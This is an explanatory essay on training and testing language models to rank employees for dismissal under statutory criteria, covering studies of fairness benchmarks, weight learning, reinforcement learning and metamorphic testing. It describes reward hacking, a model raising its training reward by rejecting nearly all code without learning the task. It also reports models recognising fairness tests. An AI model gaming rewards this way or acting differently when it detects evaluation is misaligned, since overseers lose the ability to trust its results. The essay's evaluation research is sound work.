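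Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to ask in two steps. They give the model the question and two principles from the philosopher John Rawls, one about equal liberties and the other about arranging inequalities to benefit the worst off. They ask it to identify which principle applies before it answers the question. They compared this method with asking directly, asking the model to reconsider, giving it the principles without the separate step, and showing it two solved examples from the same benchmark. They tested ten models on the four benchmarks about values, and the two-step method had the highest DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations.

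The method did less well when questions that call for equal treatment were also counted. It had the highest overall accuracy in only 12 of the 40 combinations, though it beat the direct question in 27. The affirmative action benchmark shows why, and the table gives four models' shares of correct answers on it. The shares for equal treatment are calculated from the overall accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report.

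| Model | Difference due: asked directly | Difference due: two steps | Equal treatment due: asked directly | Equal treatment due: two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 77% | 90% | 44% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 51% | 87% | 78% | 13% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 29% | 81% | 95% | 52% |
| GLM-5.1 | 12% | 79% | 99% | 63% |

GLM-5.1 gained far more than it lost. GPT-5.6-Luna and Qwen mostly became more likely to draw a distinction, whether or not there was a reason for one. An employer who used the method on those two models might get them to count A's age, but also other facts that the law excludes.

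### Evidence from inside the models

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the two principles inside seven open models. They gave a model the same question twice, once with the correct principle filled in and once with the wrong one, and recorded which neurons changed their activity most. Neurons here are small units inside the model whose activity varies with the input. The researchers then switched off the 100 neurons in each layer that had responded most to the correct principle.

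On the affirmative action questions, removing the neurons linked to difference awareness cut the DiffAware score by 17% on average. Removing the neurons linked to equal treatment cut accuracy on the equal-treatment questions by 35%. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered scores by about one percentage point or less. The models therefore seem to process the two principles in partly separate places.

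It is harder to establish whether equal treatment is the easier of the two. There were about 11% fewer neurons for equal treatment, and they tended to become active together more often, which would fit a simple habit. When Zhang and colleagues asked the questions directly, these neurons were also the more active group in over 70% of cases in six of the seven models, but in only 707 of 2,000 cases in the seventh, Gemma 2.

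But the researchers had chosen the neurons by their response to a principle written into the prompt. Switching them off may only have stopped the model from using that principle, which would lower its score even if the same neurons had little effect when the prompt didn't include one. The experiment is better evidence that models can represent both principles than that a shortcut explains their mistakes.

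### Two ways the two-step method fails

Models often go wrong in the first step, when they choose a principle. Half the questions call for different treatment, so a model with good judgment would choose that principle about half the time. Llama 3 chose it at least 98.9% of the time on all four benchmarks. Kimi-K2.6 chose it for 98.9% of the questions about offensive statements and almost never for those about cultural appropriation. In nine of the ten models, the average split was more lopsided than 80 to 20. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models now take the shortcut when choosing the principle instead of when making the decision.

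Having the correct principle doesn't always help a model answer the question. When the researchers filled in the correct principle themselves, GPT-5.6-Luna's overall accuracy rose from 52% to 86% on affirmative action and from 61% to 82% on cultural appropriation. But on the questions about harmful assumptions and offensive statements, most models did about as well with the wrong principle as with the right one. Perhaps the principles were little use there, since knowing that inequalities should benefit the worst off isn't enough to decide which of two jokes is more offensive.

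The affirmative action result is encouraging for legal uses. In social selection, the statute already specifies that age counts, so the employer can supply this first step and leave the model to apply it.

Zhang and colleagues left out the four benchmarks about facts, including the legal one, to avoid confusing a lack of difference awareness with a lack of knowledge. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means their study can't show whether the method works for legal rules. Also, none of the questions required a model to weigh one criterion against another, as it would have to do with A's age and B's children.

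### The case for equal treatment

Equal treatment is still the right default. German law requires employers to consider age and disability, but it lists only four criteria, and an employer can't count B's surname, religion or sex. A model that treated too many differences as relevant would discriminate in the cases where the law is strictest. Equal treatment is also easy to test, because a researcher can change one fact about a person and see whether the answer changes. Wang and colleagues, who want more difference awareness, accept that treating people differently in the wrong situation is unfair discrimination.

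Some models are already too ready to judge that a question calls for recognising a difference between groups. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked a small Llama 3 model to make this judgement for the questions in all eight benchmarks. It answered yes for 88.6% of them, although the right figure was about half. It was correct on only 11.3% of the questions that called for equal treatment, though this slightly understates its accuracy because the paper counted refusals and unclear answers as wrong.

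This result doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that models fall back on equal treatment, because the task was different. Pan and colleagues asked only whether a difference mattered, much like the first step of the two-step method, where most models also strongly tended to answer yes. When models have to choose between the groups, they often treat them alike.

Pan and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model to imitate a larger model's short explanations of the correct answers to 4,800 questions. After the full training, its accuracy on the equal-treatment questions rose to 72.6%, while its accuracy on the questions that called for a difference hardly changed, at about 65%. Training on the answers alone worked much less well, so the explanations seem to have mattered.

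After the first round of training, the model's explanations had also become more harmful on 435 of 1,624 test questions. For example, when asked whether a Catholic diocese could prefer a Catholic to run its religious education, it correctly said yes but added that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. A second round of training on safer explanations cut such cases to 119. That round used the same test questions, so the improvement on new ones might be smaller. An employer who has to give a dismissed employee reasons could still face a lawsuit over a lawful choice if the explanation is prejudiced.

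Ordinary training can also make a model less even-handed. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on examples that never mentioned people, then rewarded it for answers that another model rated as helpful. The second step improved its answers but widened the gaps between racial groups and between men and women in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. This was partly because the rating model tended to score an identical answer higher when the request mentioned a white person or a man.

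Demir and colleagues tried several ways to prevent bias from growing. Their most effective method was to take two requests that differed only in the person's race or sex, rewrite the answers so that they referred to the same person, and penalise any gap in their average ratings. This slowed the growth of bias but did not stop it.

They also tested how such training affects difference awareness. They mixed in requests where the group matters, such as a request for notable female filmmakers, and applied the penalty only where the answers should match. On questions from Wang and colleagues' benchmarks that called for a difference, including some of the legal ones, the model trained with this penalty scored lower than one trained without it. It did better in longer written answers where the group mattered. Training for equal treatment may therefore make a model worse at forced choices that call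 for a difference, and forced choices are closer to ranking employees than essays are. The evidence comes from one small model and covers only Black and white people and women and men, so it doesn't show what would happen with age or disability.

Demir and colleagues could label each request in advance according to whether the group should matter. For dismissals, the right label depends on both the fact and the law, so a developer who trained a model on A's file with one fixed label for age would teach it the wrong rule for some countries.

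## Training a model to apply prescribed weights

Dismissal laws differ in which criteria count and how much each one counts, so a model that follows them must apply different weights under different laws. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning can give a model precise weights. Their models chose one condo or refrigerator over another, not one employee over another, but the method suits any choice between options that differ on several numbers.

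### Fifty choices for each set of weights

The researchers invented 100 decision-makers and named them after characters such as Macbeth and Thor. Each always chose between two options of the same kind, such as condos for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor. The options differed on five attributes, which for condos included floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. He chose the condo with the higher weighted sum, as in a point scheme.

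The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. The examples showed the options and the choice but never the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers worked out from these which weights it was using. These weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense can't explain this, because half of the weights pointed in a direction that most people wouldn't choose.

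### Estimating weights from choices

The researchers estimated the weights by logistic regression, the method behind the Austrian jobseeker score. For two employees, a and b, the formula is:

chance of keeping a = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

Each d is the difference between a and b on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. Plunkett and colleagues divide each difference by the criterion's range, which puts floor area and ceiling height on the same scale. The software then estimates the weights that best fit the model's choices.

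Suppose a model compares many pairs of employees. When the only difference is that one is ten years older, it keeps the older one 73% of the time, which requires s = 1, so a year of age has a weight of 0.1. When the only difference is one extra child, it keeps the parent with the extra child 60% of the time, which requires s = 0.4, so a child has a weight of 0.4. One child therefore counts as much as four years of age, as in the German car-parts supplier's scheme. The weights also predict new choices. If one employee is ten years older and the other has two more children, s is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the model should keep the older one about 55% of the time.

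Real pairs differ in several ways at once, and the regression estimates all the weights together. The pairs have to include trade-offs, such as an older person with fewer children against a younger person with more. If a model always kept the older of two otherwise identical people, and always kept the parent, an evaluator could tell that it counts age and children in their favour, but not how many years of age it treats as equal to one child.

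### Wrong decisions at 0.84

If two options differ at random on every attribute, a model whose weights correlate at r with the correct ones will choose wrongly in roughly arccos(r) / π of pairs, which is 18% when r is 0.84 and 16% when r is 0.87. The true error rates may be lower, because 50 choices are few for estimating five weights and some of the mismatch is probably measurement error. Still, at an error rate of 18%, a model ranking ten employees would put about eight of the 45 pairs in the wrong order.

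Most of the mistakes would be close calls, and a German court might well accept either order. But an English council that has to follow its own scheme must get the order right even in these cases.

A high correlation can also hide a serious legal error. Suppose a scheme gives five criteria the weights 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the model uses 10, 8, 6, 4 and −2. The two sets correlate at 0.96, but the model subtracts points for the last criterion instead of adding them. If that criterion is severe disability, the model ranks people lower for being severely disabled, when the law requires it to rank them higher.

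### Asking a model for its weights

An employee can ask a German employer for the reasons behind the selection, so it would help if a model could report its weights accurately. Plunkett and colleagues asked each model to imagine making a character's decision and to report the weight it gave each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. They asked for the weights without the decision and put each question in a new conversation, so the model couldn't infer the weights from its earlier choices.

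After fine-tuning, the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models. The researchers then trained the fine-tuned models on accurate reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For 100 new characters whose preferences the models had never learned from examples, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The best result the researchers cite for people describing their own weights is about 0.80.

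An employer still shouldn't give a dismissed employee a model's report of its own weights as the reason for the decision. The training examples contained the intended weights, not the slightly different ones the models had learned. Testing on unseen characters kept this from inflating the results, but a model trained on one country's law could learn to recite the official weights while ranking people by different ones. Plunkett and colleagues also can't tell whether the models examine their own workings or merely acquired a habit of describing themselves correctly. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) found that training a model to describe what fine-tuning taught it remains fragile when the fine-tuning changes, though the paper's method improved success on unseen models by 4.7 percentage points.

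### From refrigerators to employees

A model's earlier training is unlikely to have given it a firm preference about the ceilings in a condo for Macbeth, but may well have taught it to favour younger applicants or to ignore age. Fine-tuning for dismissals would have to overcome such preferences. The condo choices were also simpler than those most laws require. Every fact was a number in a short list, and every unit of an attribute counted the same, whereas the supplier's scheme caps the points for age and doubles those for service after ten years.

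The models also learned 100 fixed sets of weights, one for each name. If parliament changed the weights, the developer would need new examples and another round of training.

Besides training a model on examples, a developer can train it to reason from the text of the rule, reward it when its answer matches a program's, or leave the ranking to a program and use the model only to extract the facts.

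### Learning from correct decisions

In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) tried fine-tuning on legal and contractual rules. Their 6,232 questions cover US income tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law, and each includes the relevant rules. A model can answer directly or write a program for the computer to run in Prolog, a language for logical rules. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to write such programs and tested it on the hardest questions, which they had excluded from its training.

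The share of correct answers on baggage fees rose from 15.9% to 53.5%, but only when the prompt also contained worked examples. Without them, the model still got none right. It never got more than 10% right on questions about how much income tax someone owed, whether it wrote a program or answered directly.

Calculating baggage fees is the closest of these tasks to applying a point scheme, because the model looks up values in a table and adds them. But all the baggage questions used the same kind of airline policy, so the improvement doesn't show that the model could apply an unfamiliar one. It's also unclear whether a model fine-tuned on people's kidney decisions could handle new kinds of choice.

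### Reasoning from the written rule

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching a model the text of a rule and training it to reason about that text before it answers. OpenAI used this method for safety policies, such as when to refuse a request. For dismissals, a model trained this way would consider age, service, dependants and disability in turn and then rank the employees. Training it on many different statutes might also enable it to apply a new one without further training.

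Reasoning about a rule can help even without training. In *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025), a model checked its reasoning against written specifications in three steps, and its compliance rate rose from 51% to 63%. With ordinary reasoning, the rate was about 57%. Even with the three steps, more than a third of the answers broke some requirement.

Short rules with illustrative cases can work better than long, detailed rules. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models to reason from safety rules of each kind, and both models did better with the short rules and cases. Under one kind of attack, for example, Llama 3 complied with 30% of harmful requests after training with cases and 38% after training with detailed rules.

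Case law may also help a model with German dismissals, because the statute doesn't explain when an employer has taken "sufficient" account of a criterion. But developers need to choose the cases carefully. The Bundesarbeitsgericht rejected the toolmaker's argument about points although he had two more than a colleague who stayed, and a model trained on many such judgments might learn that points hardly matter.

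The safety results don't measure how well a model would calculate, because refusing a request requires no arithmetic. No published study appears to have tested deliberative alignment on tax, benefit or dismissal law. A model may also fail to follow its own written reasoning. In the kidney study, reasoning models acknowledged a patient's responsibility and then set it aside.

### Rewarding the legal answer

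In reinforcement learning, a model tries answers and receives a reward for good ones. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes using formalized law to calculate that reward. A language model would translate a statute into a program, and a separate checker would test the program. It would earn the full reward if it passed all its tests, part of the reward if it was well formed but failed a test, and nothing if it was malformed. The model would write several versions of each program, and training would make the better ones more likely.

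Heydari and Leowald use German deadlines as an example of what a program can check. If an event on 31 January starts a period of one month, the period ends on the last day of February, or on the next working day if that is a weekend or holiday. In 2026 the period would end on Monday 2 March. Every such question has one correct answer. Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that they haven't yet compared their system with others.

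Dou and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on rules. It raised the fine-tuned Qwen model's score on baggage fees from 53.5% to 60.4%, but the model still calculated fewer than 10% of tax bills correctly.

A model may earn a high reward without learning the rule, even when the checker is sound. Heydari and Leowald argue that a model can't cheat a sound checker, but this is true only of the checker's own verdict. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a model had to judge whether computer code was correct, and 85% of the training examples were incorrect. Because the model was rewarded only for the right verdict, it could do well by rejecting nearly everything. Its training reward rose while its accuracy on separate examples stayed between 56% and 58%. The researchers then gave little reward for a correct rejection unless the model also found an input that made the code fail.

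A model can take similar shortcuts when ranking people. If it ranked the five employees by length of service alone, it would put seven of the ten pairs in the same order as the car-parts supplier's scheme, even though it ignored age and dependants. A developer who rewarded each correct pair would need many workforces in which ranking by service gives a different order from the full scheme.

A model can also do much better on the tasks it trained on than on new ones. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) rewarded a model for computer code that passed an automatic proof checker. The average reward reached 0.752 in training. On separate tasks it rose from 0.022 before training to only 0.539 after.

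When the law leaves the weights open, a reward for any lawful ranking would be the same whether the model put A or B second, so training would not discourage a learned preference for one of them. The developer could instead reward the model for reporting that both orders are lawful and leaving the choice to the employer.

### Extracting facts and running a program

The best results so far come from having the model extract the facts and a program do the calculation. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short descriptions of US taxpayers. The models either answered directly, with the statute in the prompt, or translated the description into Prolog facts, which a program with human-written rules used to work out the answer. GPT-4o calculated 10% of the tax bills correctly on its own and 82% with the program.

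The researchers also changed numbers in the rules and the cases, so that a model couldn't rely on answers it had seen in training. The table shows the results for GPT-5.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with the program |
|---|---|---|
| Judging claims that involve sums, original questions | 98% | 95% |
| The same, with rules and cases changed | 73% | 95% |
| Calculating the tax, original questions | 80% | 83% |
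| The same, with rules and cases changed | 74% | 89% |
| Judging claims without sums, original questions | 90% | 81% |

The drop from 98% to 73% suggests that GPT-5 had partly memorized the original questions. Some of the drop may have come from the false claims in the changed version, which were only 1% to 5% away from the correct amount. GPT-5 working alone lost only six points on calculating the tax. But the program's advantage on changed rules still matters for dismissals, because legislators and agencies change the rules for dismissals. A model that learned the US federal layoff rules before 2026 might keep ranking people mainly by tenure and service.

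GPT-5 does better on its own in the last row of the table. Those questions are about concepts, such as whether someone is a dependant, and translating the facts into Prolog seems to lose some relevant information.

A program also gives the system a simple way to decline a case. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) treat a program that fails to run within ten seconds as a refusal to answer. According to Kordjamshidi and colleagues' summary of the results, GPT-5 calculated 76% of the tax bills correctly on its own and got 24% wrong. With rules written by people, it got 50% right and 2% wrong, and declined the rest. An employer could check the declined cases by hand, but couldn't tell wrong answers from correct ones by looking at them.

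Newer models can also write the rules as code. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn US tax forms and their instructions into a program, then tested it on returns that accountants had prepared. A return counted as correct only if every figure matched.

| Model | No program | No program, with web search | Program, first version | Program, after debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
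| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% |

The percentages imply that the models completed 50 returns without a program and 40 with one, so small differences are weak evidence. The models also saw the correct results of other returns when debugging. But even before any debugging, GPT-6 improved from 38% without a program to 95% with one.

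A program can still contain the wrong rule. Han and colleagues compared 50 parts of Claude Opus 5.5's program with the reference program. They proved 43 equivalent and found cases in which the other seven gave different results. Claude's program was wrong in six of the seven. The reference program was wrong in the other, giving some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit when the instructions specified $200,000. Such errors affect everyone in the same position. When GPT-5.5 got one line of the 2024 form wrong, every return with a refund was wrong, although 91% of the individual figures were correct.

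A published program can at least be inspected. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) encodes California's food-aid rules and compares them with the facts of real cases and the notices that applicants receive. The notice is often the only public explanation of how the agency applied the rules. If B's family had $350 in savings but was refused for having $700, this kind of check could show that the notice didn't match the facts.

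### Whether a point scheme needs a trained model

An employer with an agreed point scheme may not need to train a model to apply it. A spreadsheet can add up A's points without error, and the tax results show that even current models calculate less reliably than programs. Putting a program's text in the prompt isn't a substitute for running it. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) found that pasting Prolog rules into GPT-4o's prompt didn't significantly improve its reasoning about tax law, but running the same rules was useful.

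A model's results can also change without warning. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on rules whose exceptions have their own exceptions. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right. When they repeated the other seven cases ten times each, it failed every time. By April most of those failures had disappeared under the same model name. An instruction to check each exception separately cut wrongful refusals from seven to four but led to 20 wrongful approvals. Simpson and colleagues belong to Aethis, a company with its own rule engine, so they have an interest in how the models compare with it. But the change between March and April matters to any employer who tests a model one month and uses it the next.

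The objection is right about the sum, but it is less convincing about the work that comes before it, such as working out which employees are comparable or finding a child mentioned only in a letter. However, models also make many of their mistakes in that earlier work. In the hardest housing questions that Dou and colleagues set, at least 93% of the persistent failures came from using the wrong rule, not from faulty arithmetic.

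Wrong facts about the case, such as who depended on whom, caused 42% to 52% of the persistent failures in the hardest tax calculations. Even if a model reads each fact correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets the age, service and dependants of all five employees right only 74% of the time. Training should therefore concentrate on reading the facts accurately, and someone should check them before the program ranks anyone.

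Where a law fixes no weights, the employer can usually write a formula that the works council and the employees can examine. A spreadsheet can then apply it, so ranking the staff usually doesn't require a trained model. A model could still help draft the formula by showing how each version would rank the staff.

Some judgments can't be reduced to a table of points, such as whether a medical condition made it "impossible" for a family in Newham to stay in its home. Heydari and Leowald suggest that in such cases a program can check the structure of the argument but not its conclusion. For a German dismissal, it could confirm that the written reasons address all four criteria and rely on no others. It would have flagged the toolmaker's attitude to work, but it couldn't have determined whether the remaining reasons were balanced.

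### A proposal for training data

A developer who wanted a model to follow whatever dismissal law is in its prompt could train it on many statutes, each with a program that calculates the correct answers. Nobody appears to have tested this proposal. The statutes, some real and some invented, would include lists of criteria, point schemes, fixed orders and thresholds. Using 200 statutes with 50 workforces for each would give 10,000 examples, twice as many as Plunkett and colleagues used.

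Suppose an invented statute gives workers two points per year of service, up to 20, five per dependant, and ten if they are under 30. Worker B gets 28 points, C 20, D 19, E 14 and A 12. A second version omits the points for being under 30, which leaves E with four points and puts A ahead of E. A model trained on both versions would have to read the statute to get both rankings right, since a general preference for older or younger workers would fail on one version.

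The developer should draw each of the employees' facts independently at random. In real firms, older people tend to have longer service, so a model could learn to use age in place of service and still do well. The files should also include randomly drawn names, sex and other facts that the statute excludes, so that these don't help to predict the answer. Many pairs of employees should have close scores, because a model can rank a pair like C and E correctly under most German schemes without knowing the weights.

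Some answers shouldn't be complete rankings. If the statute leaves the weights open, the correct answer for A and B may be that either can come first. If the statute requires performance ratings and the file contains none, the model should ask for them. The developer could also put the facts in letters and contracts and train the model to extract them before a program adds up the scores.

Training should leave out some statutes, including every statute of at least one type. If every training statute were a point scheme, success with another point scheme wouldn't show that the model could follow Sweden's rule, which ranks people by length of service and then by age. The real statutes would also need versions with changed numbers, since a model may remember the originals.

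Training a model to follow every rule in its prompt is also risky, because an employer could write an unlawful rule. Some training examples should therefore pair a statute with a company scheme that breaks it. If the scheme deducts three points from B for a foreign-sounding name, the model should refuse to apply that deduction and explain why.

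## Testing whether a ranking follows the law

An employer who uses a trained model to rank people needs evidence that the model follows the statute. If a point scheme fixes the order, the employer can compare the model's ranking with one calculated in a spreadsheet. A bare list of criteria allows several orders, so there is often no single correct answer. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. One solution is metamorphic testing, which changes the input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should. For example, a tester who doesn't know how much tax a blind person owes can still check that the software doesn't calculate a higher tax for them than for an otherwise identical sighted person.

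### Tax software that failed such tests

Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, used this method on OpenTaxSolver, a free US tax program. They worked with legal and tax experts to write 16 rules about how two related tax returns should compare. Under one rule, a person aged 65 or over must do at least as well as a younger person whose return is otherwise the same. Their tool generated taxpayers, changed a fact about each and compared the results in tens of thousands of tests.

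The 2018 and 2019 versions of the program passed two tests about who could claim a credit for low earners, but the 2020 version failed both. For 2021 the law extended the credit to married people who file separately, and the program then passed one of the two tests, although nobody had fixed the fault. A language model that ignores the statute could also pass a test by luck.

Researchers have since applied the method to language models. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 such tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. It warns that changing the input can accidentally alter its meaning, and that two different outputs may both be acceptable. Both problems arise with dismissals. Replacing "wife" with "partner" in B's file could remove a legal duty of support, and it may be lawful to rank either A or B first.

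The seven tests in this table apply the same idea to the five employees.

| Test | What the evaluator does | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Includes an employee whom others dominate, such as E | That employee never ranks above them |
| Excluded facts | Changes B's name or nationality | The ranking stays the same |
| Change of statute | Replaces the German rule with the Swedish one | The order becomes C, D, A, B, E |
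| Weights | Estimates the weights from many choices | Each trade-off lies in the lawful range |
| Stability | Rewords, reorders and repeats the request | The ranking stays the same |
| Decided cases | Presents the facts of a court ruling | The answer agrees with the ruling |
| Stated reasons | Asks which criterion decided the choice | The model names the one with the most influence |

Researchers have tried versions of most of these tests on language models in other settings, such as hiring, lending and bail. Nobody appears to have run all seven on dismissals, so the procedure as a whole is a proposal.

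### Dominance

Under the German criteria, a model must never rank E above A, B, C or D for keeping a job. A random ranking of the five passes this test one time in five, so the evaluator needs many invented workforces. Because almost any model will put E last, these should include close pairs, such as A and a copy of A who is a year younger.

The test detects when a model counts a criterion in the wrong direction. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) found such an error in GPT-3.5, which was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail if the suspect had committed more crimes. A reviewer can tell this is an error without knowing the right bail decision.

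A dominance test doesn't check how much each criterion counts. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from US income tax. A single person who earned $20,000 owed 10% on the first $11,600 and 12% on the rest, or $2,168. A faulty program that charges 12% on everything would charge $2,400. It still charges people more when they earn more, so it passes the equivalent of a dominance test.

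The evaluator also has to use the right criteria, since a model that ranks E first may be correct under the French or US federal rules.

### Excluded facts

Changing only B's name shouldn't change B's place in the ranking. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, ran a test of this kind on five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, they used names to suggest an applicant's race and sex. They found no reliable difference between groups in any of their 36 planned comparisons.

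A result like this means little unless the test could have found a bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore added disparities of known size to some of the triage rankings. Their analysis measured an added disparity of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, but it couldn't reliably detect disparities of 0.10 or less.

The averages could also hide errors that affect individuals. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that changing only the name on a résumé can raise one person's score and lower another's, with no consistent direction. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found no overall effect of names, but found signs of one for particular combinations of model and job. An employee could lose a job because of a name even if the average shows no effect, so the evaluator should count how many rankings change when only a name is changed.

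That count needs a baseline, because a model may change its answer even when the file stays the same. Suppose the evaluator changes the name in 1,000 files and the ranking changes in 60. If the ranking also changes in 58 when the evaluator resubmits the original files unchanged, there is no evidence that the name matters, though the model is too unstable to use. If it changes in only five, the name almost certainly matters.

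Models can also recognize the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran presented the same application under four names, the models ranked the four candidates equal every time. Asked what such a request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, but only 2% of the time when the applications also differed in quality. The evaluator should therefore make the test harder to recognize by changing names among employees who also differ in other ways.

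A model that ignores the whole file would pass this test. *Can AI Judge You?* found that yes-or-no decisions often failed to respond even to relevant changes in a résumé. The evaluator should therefore add a child to B's file in some trials and check that B moves up when the law requires it. Even then, the test does not detect bias triggered by something other than the name, such as a foreign school that appears in both versions of the file.

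### Change of statute

Replacing the German car-parts supplier's scheme with section 22 of the Swedish Act should change the order from C, B, A, D, E to C, D, A, B, E. A model that keeps B in second place regardless of the rules fails the test. The most similar published work is Kordjamshidi and colleagues' test on tax law, in which changing the numbers in the rules lowered GPT-5's accuracy.

A model may have learned the Swedish rule in training and apply it without using the text in the prompt. To catch this, the evaluator could also use an invented statute that protects the newest recruits. The order should then become E, B, A, D, C. Another version could change only the section numbers and the wording, and the ranking should stay the same.

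The example of five employees doesn't test the Swedish rule for ties, because no two of them have the same length of service. Giving B the same length of service as D would test it.

### Weights

To measure how much a child counts relative to years of age, the evaluator has the model choose between many pairs of employees, then estimates the weights with logistic regression, as Plunkett and colleagues did for condos. The important result is the ratio of one weight to another. In the four German schemes, one child counts as much as four to seven years of age. No court has set those figures as limits, and three years would probably be lawful too, so the evaluator should agree on the acceptable range with labour lawyers before seeing the results.

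Suppose they settle on a range of three to seven, and the estimated ratio is six. If the standard error of each weight is 5% of its value and the two errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.2 to 6.8, so the model passes. With a quarter as many comparisons, the standard errors would double and the interval would run from about 4.3 to 7.7, so the evaluator couldn't exclude a ratio above seven.

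A single weight for each criterion can hide a mistake. In the supplier's scheme, years of service after the tenth count double, but a model that counts every year equally could produce the same average weight. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues solve the equivalent problem in tax by comparing how much tax rises with income on each side of a threshold, which exposes the flat 12% rate. In the supplier's scheme, going from 14 to 15 years of service should help an employee twice as much as going from eight to nine. Going from age 56 to 57 should make no difference, because the age points stop at 55.

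The regression can also include sex and nationality, and their weights should be close to zero. But the estimates come from tidy tables of facts, so they don't measure whether the model would notice a child mentioned only in a letter.

### Stability

The five employees can appear in the prompt in 120 different orders, and the ranking should be the same each time. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's place by an average of 0.11 positions. This effect was small, but at least as large as any effect of race or sex they measured. The evaluator should also use a realistic number of employees, since *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models make worse choices as the list of candidates grows and increasingly favour those near the top.

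Adding someone who has no chance of coming first shouldn't change how the others rank. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between two applicants with opposite strengths. One nurse, for example, had three years' experience of clinical decisions and six of patient care, and the other had the reverse. The researchers then added a third nurse with two and five years. The first nurse beat this one on both counts, but the second didn't. With the third applicant added, the models chose the one who beat the newcomer on both counts more often in all six occupations tested, except GPT-4 with engineers. A warning in the prompt didn't remove the effect. Both models are old, but the test is easy to repeat. Adding a sixth employee, aged 55 with five years' service and no dependants, shouldn't help A against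 B.

Every check needs repeated runs, and the evaluator should look at each run separately before combining them. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found that pooling a model's answers produced a coherent ranking that matched none of the model's individual sets of choices. The table shows how this can happen with three runs.

| Run | A or B | B or C | A or C |
|---|---|---|---|
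| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | A | C | A |
| 3 | B | B | A |
| Majority | A | B | A |

The majority gives the order A, B, C, but no single run does, and the first run contradicts itself.

Stable rankings are not evidence that the weights are lawful. Suppose a model gives one point per year of age, one per year of service and a tenth of a point per dependant. It always ranks the five employees C, A, B, D, E, the same order as under the German pet-food factory's scheme. It never contradicts itself or changes its ranking between runs, so zeta and tau are both 1. It ignores names, and it passes the dominance test because every weight is positive. But it gives a child about the same weight as five weeks of age, which would almost certainly be a gross error under German law.

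Comparing a suitable pair of employees reveals the model's error. Suppose both have five years' service, but one is 40 with three children and the other is 41 with none. The model keeps the childless employee by 46 points to 45.3, although all four German schemes put the parent at least 11 points ahead.

### Decided cases

Court rulings supply some answers that the other tests can't. The German pension ruling allows an employer to count age against someone who can draw a full old-age pension within two years of the job's end. An evaluator could describe two employees, one who can draw that pension 20 months after the job ends and one who can draw it after 30, and ask whether their age may count against them. The correct answer is yes for the first employee and no for the second. If the only pension the first employee can draw that early is the one for severely disabled people, the correct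 answer for that employee is also no.

Each question should have three possible answers, because the law may require, permit or forbid a ranking. A model has misread the pension ruling if it treats the ruling as an order to dismiss older people first, or if it accepts a selection based on the pension alone.

Wang and colleagues built part of their difference awareness benchmark from US case law, but no published test appears to use German dismissal rulings. A model may have read those rulings in training, so an evaluator building such a test should change the dates and other details until the correct answer changes too. The test can show that a model is missing a legal rule, but not how often it gets ordinary cases right, because the disputes that reach the highest courts tend to be unusual.

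### Stated reasons

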